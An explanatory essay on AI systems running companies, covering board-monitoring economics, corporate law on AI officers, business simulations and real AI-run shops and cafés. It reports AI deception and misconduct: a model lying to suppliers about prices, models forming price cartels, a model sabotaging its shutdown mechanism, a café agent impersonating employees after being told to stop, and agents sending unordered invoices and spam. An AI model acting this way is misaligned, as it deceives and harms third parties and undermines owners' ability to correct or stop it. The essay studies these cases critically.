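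In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal but may not be able to assess it correctly. If she can't, she can ask the board, which can often help. But asking suggests she isn't very good at her job, so the board may replace her. Shareholders therefore want a somewhat lenient board, because a strict one would never hear about her problems. With an AI adviser, she can get help without telling anyone.

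She asks the board only if that is at least as good for her as asking the AI in secret:

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

Here w is her bonus if the deal succeeds, and B is what keeping her job is worth to her. The board's help fails with probability η, because helping her distracts the board from its other duties. π is the probability that the board dismisses her for asking for help, and κ (kappa) is the probability that the AI solves a problem she couldn't.

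One of Ferreira and Li's examples, scaled to a deal worth $10 million, works out as follows. Her job is worth $480,000 to her, finding the deal costs her $200,000 of effort, and the board's help works 60% of the time. Without AI, the best arrangement for shareholders is a $400,000 bonus and a 50% chance of dismissal if she asks for help. Asking is then worth exactly as much to her as keeping quiet:

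asking the board: 0.6 × $400,000 + 0.5 × $480,000 = $480,000

keeping quiet: $480,000

If an AI can solve 20% of the problems the chief executive can't, asking it in secret is worth $560,000 to her, so she stops talking to the board. To get her to talk again, shareholders choose a friendlier board, which dismisses her only 28% of the time. They also cut her bonus to about $333,000, since she needs less pay when her job is safer. She ends up no better off, and the firm is worse off because it keeps some chief executives it should have replaced.

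AI can still be good for the firm if it also makes the chief executive better at her own work, but that makes her even harder to dismiss. If AI increased her abilities by half, the chance of dismissal would fall to about 23%.

Giving the board AI as well only partly offsets the effect. Suppose AI improves the board's advice by the same 20 percentage points, so that the advice works 80% of the time. With the bonus at $333,000, the board could dismiss the chief executive up to 42% of the time before she stopped asking for advice. To raise that limit back to 50%, the board's advice would have to work 92% of the time. Ferreira and Li conclude that AI would have to help directors considerably more than it helps chief executives to undo the effect.

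More surprisingly, AI that helps the board discover problems for itself makes no difference in the model. The shareholders' arrangement already makes it worthwhile for the chief executive to report them, so the board learns nothing new. Such AI would help if the board could prove that she had hidden a problem and her contract penalized her for it, but Ferreira and Li think the problems that reach a chief executive are too unpredictable for such contracts.

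The model predicts that boards will be less independent and dismissals fewer where chief executives use AI, but researchers have not yet tested this. Some evidence supports its assumptions about human behaviour. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know", although they were right less often.

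The model assumes a human chief executive with a career to protect, so it is less informative about a firm that an AI runs by itself. An AI manager may have no career to protect by hiding its failures, and its owner can record everything it reads and writes, which is impossible with a person. But the records are useful only if someone can understand them. Ferreira and Li get a bleaker result when they let the AI find deals too. Once the AI is good enough at this, shareholders stop paying the chief executive to look for deals, and the optimal level of monitoring falls to its minimum.

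Few firms have gone that far. An earlier draft of *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites a survey in which only 54% of the most advanced users of AI agents were pursuing uses where the AI both decides and acts by itself.

### Who may legally run a company

The law in most countries assumes that people run companies. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. It doesn't explicitly require this of officers, such as the chief executive, and leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws and board. But a court might still not accept an AI as an officer, because an AI isn't a legal person.

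In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires only one of a company's directors to be human, and its official notes explain that other companies can fill the remaining seats. A stricter rule would require every director to be human, but it isn't fully in force, and Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors* confirms that companies may still sit on boards. In Germany, only individuals with full legal capacity may sit on either of a stock corporation's two boards, according to Lexin Legal.

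None of this stops an AI from making the decisions while a human director signs the paperwork, as Byrnes pointed out. Delaware law lets a board have others manage the business under its direction. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI could count as such an expert, but a director could rely on an employee who passed on the AI's report.

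British law makes this riskier for the director. EMG UK lists independent judgement among a director's duties, and someone who signs whatever an AI produces is hardly exercising it. The people behind the arrangement cannot avoid responsibility simply by leaving their names off the register, because a person who acts as a director without a formal appointment will generally count as one, according to Lewis Silkin's *Directors and their general duties* (2021). A court can therefore hold some person responsible, but that person may have had little idea what the AI was doing.

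*Looking back from 2041*, the fictional history of the coming decades, describes where this could lead. Companies first automate single tasks while experts watch closely for errors, then automate the monitoring too. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, but automated management spreads quickly over the next few years, and many slower companies go out of business because they can't match the automated companies' prices. By 2041, all but two small countries still require human boards, but board members increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI. The override rate in such a company would be close to zero, even though people still signed every decision.

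The story isn't a prediction, and it is less gloomy than *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the story, automated firms cause less harm that people can sue over than the human-run firms they replaced. Regulators break up the largest conglomerates, and after a series of scandals, the United States and the European Union make providers of management software liable for helping firms break the law. But some small providers still sell software that helps clients break the law. These providers go bankrupt when courts catch their clients, but on average they still make money for their owners.

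A bill in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has a similar ban. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to blame a human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill went to a committee in October 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). These bans cover who holds the job title, so a company might comply by appointing a human who signs off on an AI's decisions.

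Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that would let an AI agent sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits under a regulator's supervision. Transparency is still a big question, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee, has told Delaware's governor that the plan would help human owners escape liability. In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also proposed a new type of company for AI-run businesses, according to *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026).

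### Making AI agents identifiable

Comer worries that nobody would be responsible when an AI did harm. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a type of company meant to prevent this. People would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. The company could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and a public register would list its owners.

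The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the company could act only through that key or through more limited ones that the manager issued. One AI might get a key that let it read emails, and another a key for purchases of up to $100. A bank could check a key against the register in a fraction of a second and refuse any payment the key didn't cover. Investigators could trace a payment back through the keys to the company and its owner. Many office programs already manage staff permissions this way.

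Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to punish the AI as well as its owner, because an owner can't watch everything an AI does. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should make it more careful even if it has no interest in obeying the law. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to register before doing significant business, and require the firms that deal with them to check that they are registered.

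The owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage, its victims might recover 1% of their losses. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had committed fraud or left the company with far too little money. An AI might also divide a risky business among many small companies. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could clone themselves to avoid accountability. *How to Count AIs* argues that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this. That would work only if the law set the cost high enough.

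Identifying the owner doesn't give the owner control, though. An AI with the master key could spend the company's money on anything. If the AI's goals differed from the owner's, the owner could take out the money and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues think the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally let the AI use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary.

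They also answer the objection that A-corps would hasten the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They argue that the profits from automation will go somewhere, that A-corps would at least be easy to tax, and that people could still vote to ban AI from critical industries or limit the size of companies that hadn't earned trust. This is a good reply if voters keep their power. But Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to listen less to voters as they depend less on voters' work and taxes, so the two sides disagree mainly about politics rather than company law.

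### Whether owners can simply switch the AI off

The obvious objection to these worries is that owners can always dismiss an AI manager, and their legal right to do so is fairly strong. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors without giving a reason, though they generally need one if only some of the directors are up for election each year. A new board could then cancel the AI's contract, and the AI would have no notice period or right to sue for unfair dismissal.

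But the threat of dismissal works only if the owner knows that something is wrong and has a better alternative. The hypothetical firm earns $1 million a year under human managers and $1.4 million with an AI that the owner rents at cost. If the AI diverted $300,000 a year to some purpose of its own, she would still earn $1.1 million, which is more than she earned under human managers. She might never suspect anything, and if she did, going back would cost her $100,000 a year.

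She is much better off if another developer offers an equally good AI. If switching costs $50,000, she gains $250,000 in the first year by changing managers. Competition between developers therefore protects owners as well as customers. It protects them less if the AI systems share the same faults, and it doesn't return decisions to people, because the new manager is also an AI.

An AI might also resist its owners' control. *How to Count AIs* cites tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. It resisted less when its instructions said to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. OpenAI has since replaced o3 with much newer models, and interfering with a program in a test is much easier than keeping a landlord out of a shop.

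The objection is therefore strong for a single small firm today. It would be weaker in an economy that had relied on AI managers for 20 years, because of the anticipatory disinvestment Kulveit and colleagues describe. The owner of one café could probably still find a person to run it. A country whose AI systems ran most of its food distribution couldn't safely switch them off until it had trained thousands of people to do work that nobody there had done for a generation.

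## How AI systems perform in simulated companies

Owners will come to depend on AI managers only if the AI manages well. Link 1 of the argument is that AI manages companies better than people do. Simulated companies are the cheapest place to test this because a bad decision loses no real money. Researchers can also put a dozen managers in charge of the same firm and compare the results.

### The car company game

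In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o model play the chief executive of a car company. The game drew on real data about prices, car sales and shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Players had to maximise the company's market value and avoid being dismissed by a virtual board for as long as possible. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the experiment had 344 participants and ran from February to July. According to Entrepreneur, the players included college students and senior executives at a South Asian bank.

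heise online's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o beat the people on almost every measure. Its cars appealed to buyers and its costs were low. But the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. When the pandemic reached the game's market, demand became unpredictable, prices collapsed, and GPT-4o adapted too slowly. The best students had expanded their companies more carefully and could still change course. According to TechSpot, the bank executives lasted longer than GPT-4o but not as long as the students, and were overconfident in much the same way as GPT-4o.

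A manager can therefore have better figures in most years and still be worse for the owner. Suppose an AI earns 20% a year for four years and then loses 60% in a slump. It turns $100 into about $83. A cautious human manager who earns 8% a year and loses 10% in the slump turns $100 into about $122:

AI: 1.20⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 0.83

human: 1.08⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 1.22

An investor who compared the two after four years would have chosen the AI.

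The Cambridge researchers concluded that AI couldn't take on the full responsibility of a chief executive. One game and one model are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since one of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, had founded the company that designed the game. The model, GPT-4o, is also long out of date, but newer models have shown a similar mix of high profits and sudden failure.

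### A year with a vending machine

The most recent results come from Vending-Bench 2, the simulation used to measure the 111-day gap between Chinese and Western developers. Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model looks for suppliers online, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

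Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute other goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance after a simulated year.

GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Scores have risen quickly. xAI went from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5.

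These are modest profits for a business. GPT-6 Astra's profit of about $15,000 a year comes to $41 a day, and a person who made the same profit by looking after the machine for ten hours a week would earn about $29 an hour. The AI costs much less than that person would. Fees for a simulated year are $810 with Astra and $104 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 in profit. After fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381, so an owner would have little reason to pay extra for the stronger model.

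### One purchase, step by step

Andon Labs publishes some of the models' emails and reasoning, which show where part of the money comes from. One run with Claude Opus 5.5 included this sequence in its first week:

1. Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount that would have brought sodas down to $1.00 each.
2. The supplier refused, and Opus 5.5 paid $1.35.
3. Thirteen steps after paying, on day 6, it wrote to a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. It listed equally false prices for water, energy drinks, chips and candy.
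4. The new supplier matched the false prices.

The lie cut the cost of a soda by 35 cents, or about 26%. If the machine sold 20 sodas a day, that would save more than $2,500 a year, a large part of the money Opus 5.5 usually ends up with. On day 200 of a simulated year, Opus 5.5 also took the prices it had really paid, multiplied them by about 0.79, and told a new supplier that an earlier distributor had charged those amounts.

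In Vending-Bench, an AI plays the supplier. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises this design because the simulated supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, or known that nobody sells sodas as cheaply as the model claimed. Some of the profit may therefore come from the supplier being easier to fool than a real one. But a model can do well without lying. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and made far more money than Opus 5.5.

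Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' vending machines at the same location. In four games between three models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Sol and Grok each made about a quarter less than they had alone, and Opus 5.5 made about an eighth less. Some of the difference may have gone to customers through lower prices, as in the town of bakeries, but the machines also had to share customers.

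Competing models can avoid a price war by agreeing on prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Opus 5 made more money than Opus 5.5 when each ran a machine alone, so an owner who compared only their final balances in those solo runs would have chosen the model that fixes prices.

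### Five hundred days at a software company

Chen and colleagues' simulation is more like a chief executive's job. The model runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. For 500 days it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can search 19 tables of company records, but these don't include how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. The model has to infer both from which customers cancel and what people complain about on social media. Most spending takes weeks to bring in revenue, and the run ends if the company's cash falls below zero.

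Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Only three models finished their best run with at least as much money as they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Nine others lost money in their best run, and the remaining four went bankrupt in all three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, around day 190.

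This unreliability matters less to investors who can spread their money across several companies. A founder who put her savings into a single company run by GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have lost them, but an investor who put $1 million into each of the three companies would have turned $3 million into $11.3 million. Three runs are far too few to estimate the odds. Still, a large fund can afford an AI manager that fails often and occasionally does very well, and most small owners can't. This is a better reason than the one Vincent and colleagues give for expecting large pools of capital to earn more.

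A simple program with no AI did better than every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, focused its advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and bought computing capacity according to recent use.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Chen and colleagues tried various settings for the program in the simulation and reported the best one. The models had to learn about the market while running the company, as a human founder would. The result shows that a simple plan could have made $15.8 million, but an ordinary manager might not have found that plan either.

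The scoring counts only cash on the last day, so it can also reward a company that has lost all its customers, which an owner might hate. GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customers dwindle to none by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of the run, though both companies still had cash at the end. Fable 5 still had customers in the final week, so a buyer would probably pay much more for its company than the extra $1.3 million it held in cash.

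Much of the difficulty comes from competition. When the model improves NovaMind's product, a simulated competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. Real rivals could copy the whole improvement, so simulated profits may overstate what a real AI-run firm would earn.

The software that connects a model to the simulated company also affects its performance. Fable 5 did better through a minimal program that Chen and colleagues wrote than through Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better through that program than through OpenAI's Codex. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into Claude Code and Codex suit programming better than management. A poor result may therefore be due as much to the software as to the model.

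### Payroll and dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn whom to trust. The model manages a company with $200,000 and eight employees for a simulated year, choosing contracts and assigning employees to them. Each completed contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so the monthly payroll keeps growing.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the model accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs the company 35% of the advertised fee. Dishonest clients pay as well as the others, so the model can identify them only by tracking whose jobs keep failing. It can see only the last 20 turns of its history, so it has to record anything it will need later in its notes.

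Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and three of those finished with more than $1 million. The best models wrote down which clients to avoid and then mostly avoided them. Models made no such list in two-thirds of all runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a good policy but didn't follow it. On turn 7 of one run, it noted that it should do one job at a time and accept a job only if the team could finish before the deadline. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven jobs at once over that run, and it went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

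Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of $1.27 million, but GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, was close behind with $1.21 million. A run cost about $86 with Opus 4.6 and less than $8 with GLM-5, and both costs are small compared with those averages. If open-weight models came as close to the leading model in real companies, the capture share would be small.

### A shop with real suppliers' prices

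*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the Chinese online marketplace Alibaba, describes the simulation that most closely resembles a real trading business. A model starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from real Alibaba.com listings. The model has to pay for freight, tariffs, storage and daily overheads, and it needs official approval before selling in a new market.

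Fifteen models each ran the simulated shop ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of $188,488, while MiniMax M2.5 lost most of its money and finished with $20,856. The shop lost money in 51% of runs, and only four models never fell below their starting capital. The best program designed by human experts reached $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. The program kept updating its estimates of demand and used them to decide what to stock, what to charge and where to advertise.

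Models could succeed either by charging high prices or by selling more at lower margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro sold about two-thirds of its stock at an average margin of 52%, while GPT-5.6 Sol sold 94% at a margin of 39%.

Some failures were much more basic. When a tariff rose, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, added it to its prices and stopped selling to the United States for a while. It then resumed sales there on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff, and one order brought in $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country, left freight and tariffs out of its minimum price, and lost $34 on the corresponding order. But Gemini made similar mistakes. It underestimated the delivery cost of another product and sold it at a margin of minus 37%.

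GPT-5.5 recovered from trouble, which GPT-4o couldn't do in the car game. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold the slow-moving goods, paused its advertising, raised prices that were too low and made foreign buyers pay for freight. A slump would be a harder test, because a shop can't fix a market-wide collapse by changing its own prices.

Obeying the law also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid no fines for selling without approval, while MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital. As long as someone catches violations, fines like these give even an AI that pursues only profit a reason to follow the rules.

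### Whether any of this beats a person

The best models multiplied their starting money by very different amounts:

| Simulation | Best model | Program without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 33 times (average) | not reported |
| CEO-Bench | 12.6 times (best of three runs) | 15.8 times |
| YC-Bench | 6.4 times (average) | a greedy program, used as a minimum standard |
| Business Arena | 2.4 times (average) | 5.5 times |

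An AI-run firm couldn't expect to earn these returns. A program that follows a few fixed rules can't turn $1 million into $15.8 million in 500 days in the real software industry. The multiples depend mostly on how profitable each simulated market is, and a vending business that starts with $500 can easily grow 33-fold because the amounts are so small. A score is informative only when compared with another manager's score in the same simulation.

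Tests of link 1 should compare AI systems with human managers, and only the Cambridge game did. Its human players were bank executives and students, a fairly weak comparison because neither running a bank nor studying for a degree is good preparation for running a car company. If the students outlasted the executives, the game may have rewarded something other than business experience.

The expert-designed programs are a better guide to human skill, but they probably set the standard too high. Pan and colleagues restricted the programs to information that the models could also see, but the designers were on the team that built the market and probably had a good idea of which information mattered. Experienced shop owners with the same tools and only one attempt might do much worse than the programs, and might even do worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the published scores can't show whether they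 would.

The evidence lacks the comparison that matters most for the wider argument, between an AI running a firm alone and a human manager advised by the same AI. An AI-run firm would usually compete with firms whose managers have such advice. The Cambridge researchers recommended combining people and AI, but their game tested GPT-4o against unassisted people. If a person with an AI adviser earned as much as the AI alone, a firm would gain nothing by handing over control, however badly unassisted people did.

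AI systems are likely to improve relative to people in these simulations, though, since a person's score would stay roughly the same over time. Developers have already replaced most of the models tested with stronger ones, and the best Vending-Bench scores are still rising. Newer models may already come much closer to the best program in Business Arena than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### What the simulations leave out

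A model may behave differently if it knows that the company isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628, and 新智元 reports that it recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result. Even so, the score isn't a reliable measure of how Fable 5.2 would run a real vending machine, where it might be bolder or less careful.

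Simulated companies also have no history before the simulation and no business to protect after it ends. Opus 5.5 could lie to a supplier on day 6 because the supplier could not warn colleagues or call a lawyer. Real wholesalers talk to one another, and those that give a shop 30 days to pay do so because they trust the owner. A model that profits from deception in a one-year simulation might lose its credit in the second year of a real business. Business Arena penalizes illegal sales, but the Vending-Bench score is just the bank balance, with no deduction for price fixing.

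The simulated competitors are also simpler than real ones. NovaMind's competitor follows a formula. The rivals in Business Arena change their prices and advertising, but they don't poach the manager's best employee or open a shop next door to drive it out of business. In YC-Bench, the model can't hire or dismiss anyone. Business Arena also replaces websites and inboxes with simple tools, so it doesn't test whether a model can run a real online shop without breaking something.

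Simulations are good at holding everything except the manager constant. Business Arena can save a shop at any moment and restore it exactly, including the model's own files. Researchers could let one manager run the shop, then return to the same morning and give it to another. A difference in profit would then not be due to the location, the products or an earlier manager's decisions. Investors can't do this with real firms, so they might need to compare hundreds of them to detect a small premium.

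But such an experiment would still measure skill only in the simulated market. A model that sells well to simulated customers may not be able to attract real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models started businesses with real money, and those businesses had few sales and were losing money.

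## What happened when AI systems ran real businesses

Since 2025, three companies have put AI systems in charge of real vending machines, shops, websites and small software firms. Only the vending machines have clearly made money.

### From free snacks to a profit

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small vending shop in a San Francisco office, according to IntuitionLabs. By August there were seven AI-run vending machines, most of them at AI companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and took requests from office workers through the messaging service Slack. They could also pay Andon Labs to refill a machine or help with an order. These were tiny firms, but they were AI-run in the sense that AI agents made the consequential decisions.

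The first agent in Anthropic's office gave goods away, turned down good deals and imagined that it had a body, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. Success in simulation was a poor guide to how agents would perform with real customers. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in Vending-Bench, the predecessor of Vending-Bench 2. But office workers, unlike most simulated customers, can spend hours pressing an agent for a discount. Wall Street Journal reporters deliberately talked another of the vending machines into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

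Better models fixed much of this. By the end of 2025, the best of them could run a vending machine at a profit, technews reports. In June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right, but he didn't describe any test in which a person ran the same machine. An office vending machine is also one of the easiest businesses to run, because customers walk past it every day and it needs no staff except someone to fill it. Its profit is so small that even a perfect manager could add little to it.

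About 25 Fortune journalists gave a newer agent, Vendo, the harder job of buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was probably harder to fool than the Wall Street Journal's machine. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson acknowledged that the agent is very good at a single task but struggles with a hundred at once.

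### A gift shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two businesses that have to pay rent and wages: Andon Market, the San Francisco gift shop that the agent Luna runs, and Andon Café in Stockholm.

In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and acted only after a reminder. Most human managers would have noticed the problem much earlier. Slashdot reports that the local news site SFGate visited the shop in September and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business that was losing money fast.

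The café's agent, Mona, at first ran on Google's Gemini and was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. It handled tasks that many first-time café owners would find difficult. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. Lichtenberg reports that it also interviewed applicants by phone and that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

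Mona was much worse at routine ordering. It sometimes bought too much bread and sometimes ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory. Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process at once.

Other mistakes were unrelated to memory. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Mona also wrote to alcohol licensing officials under an employee's name to try to get a faster reply. After being told to stop, it used another employee's name.

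The café opened on 18 April and sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink in its first two weeks, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). It had 50 to 80 customers a day, so they spent an average of roughly $5 to $8 each. But the café had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of more than $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so the loss at that point was not evidence of bad management.

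Later sales figures are more worrying. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days its AI fees matched or exceeded its revenue. If customers still spend $5 to $8 each, ten sales bring in $50 to $80, probably too little to pay one barista for a full shift.

Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The café was still losing money in November, after the switch. Many of the first customers presumably came out of curiosity, and Mona didn't find enough regulars to replace them. A human owner might have failed too, because Stockholm has many cafés.

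Technews reports that Andon Labs thinks both businesses have improved with each new model and will eventually make a profit. In June, Petersson estimated that AI could run something like Walmart in about two years. That seems optimistic, since the café still gets fewer than ten customers a day after nearly seven months. But Walmart already has customers, and running an established company may be easier for an AI than starting a new one.

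### An app for a day and seven agents for three

Bottleneck Labs tests AI agents by giving them real money and computers. In its first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours and $350 to grow an existing iPhone app with 61 users. Its report *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* says that the agent quickly improved the app's code but then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It couldn't post on sites such as Reddit, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple or Meta.

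As the deadline approached, the agent tried to gain users by spending $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 product testers, and it arranged rewards for those who bought the app. It also sent a lot of unwanted email and changed the price six times in 12 hours, finally making the app free. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The bank balance fell by only $99.50, and the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

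The second trial gave seven models 72 hours, $300 each and an instruction to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and earned nothing. They spent about $360 of their combined capital, and the computing cost about $2,800, so each model would have had to earn about $450 to break even.

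Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. After email services restricted its messages, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered. xAI's Grok 4.5 collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so many offers that one complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices before anyone paid.

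If people had paid a tenth of what Qwen billed them, it would have taken in $1,235, about four times its starting capital. It would easily have come first in the trial, and an investor who saw only its revenue would have thought it a talented manager. A real company would have faced refunds, complaints and possibly prosecution, but perhaps only after the 72 hours ended. The short deadline and the instruction to make as much money as possible probably encouraged this behaviour. Even so, a high early return from an AI manager is weak evidence of skill unless someone has checked how the manager earned it.

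### Skyfall's three acquisitions

Skyfall AI is testing AI managers on companies that already have customers. According to PYMNTS, it planned in July 2026 to buy one small online business and double that business's revenue in six months. Under the plan, people would only sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

By November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put them under a network of AI agents called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Steve-001 had been running the third for only a week.

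Steve uses a model, written in code, of how a business's customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Before starting an advertising campaign, for example, Steve can use the model to estimate how many buyers each option would bring and what it would cost. A separate program checks the chosen action against the owner's rules. It then allows the action, allows it but informs the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 automatically and require approval for anything larger. Afterwards, Steve compares the result with its forecast and can change its own instructions.

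Steve made one such change to its rules after two agents kept passing a website update back and forth. One of them didn't have the access it needed to make the update. A coordinating agent now settles these disputes. Many human organisations have solved the same problem in the same way.

The first business has already met Skyfall's target, the most encouraging result so far from an AI in charge of a company. But Skyfall AI announced only the growth rate, not the profit or the revenue in dollars. A business that took in $500 a month could double its sales with a few new customers. The second business is perhaps more informative, because its revenue had fallen steadily for five years and Skyfall reports that it has now stabilised. A competent human owner might have achieved that too, especially if the previous owner had lost interest.

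People also have a larger role than Skyfall planned in July. A human owner now sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, so judged by who decides, these companies look AI-assisted rather than AI-run. Skyfall intends to spend another $2 million on five startups that Steve would run "completely autonomously". If Skyfall publishes the startups' profits and how often people overrule Steve, the startups will be a better test of link 1.

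### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

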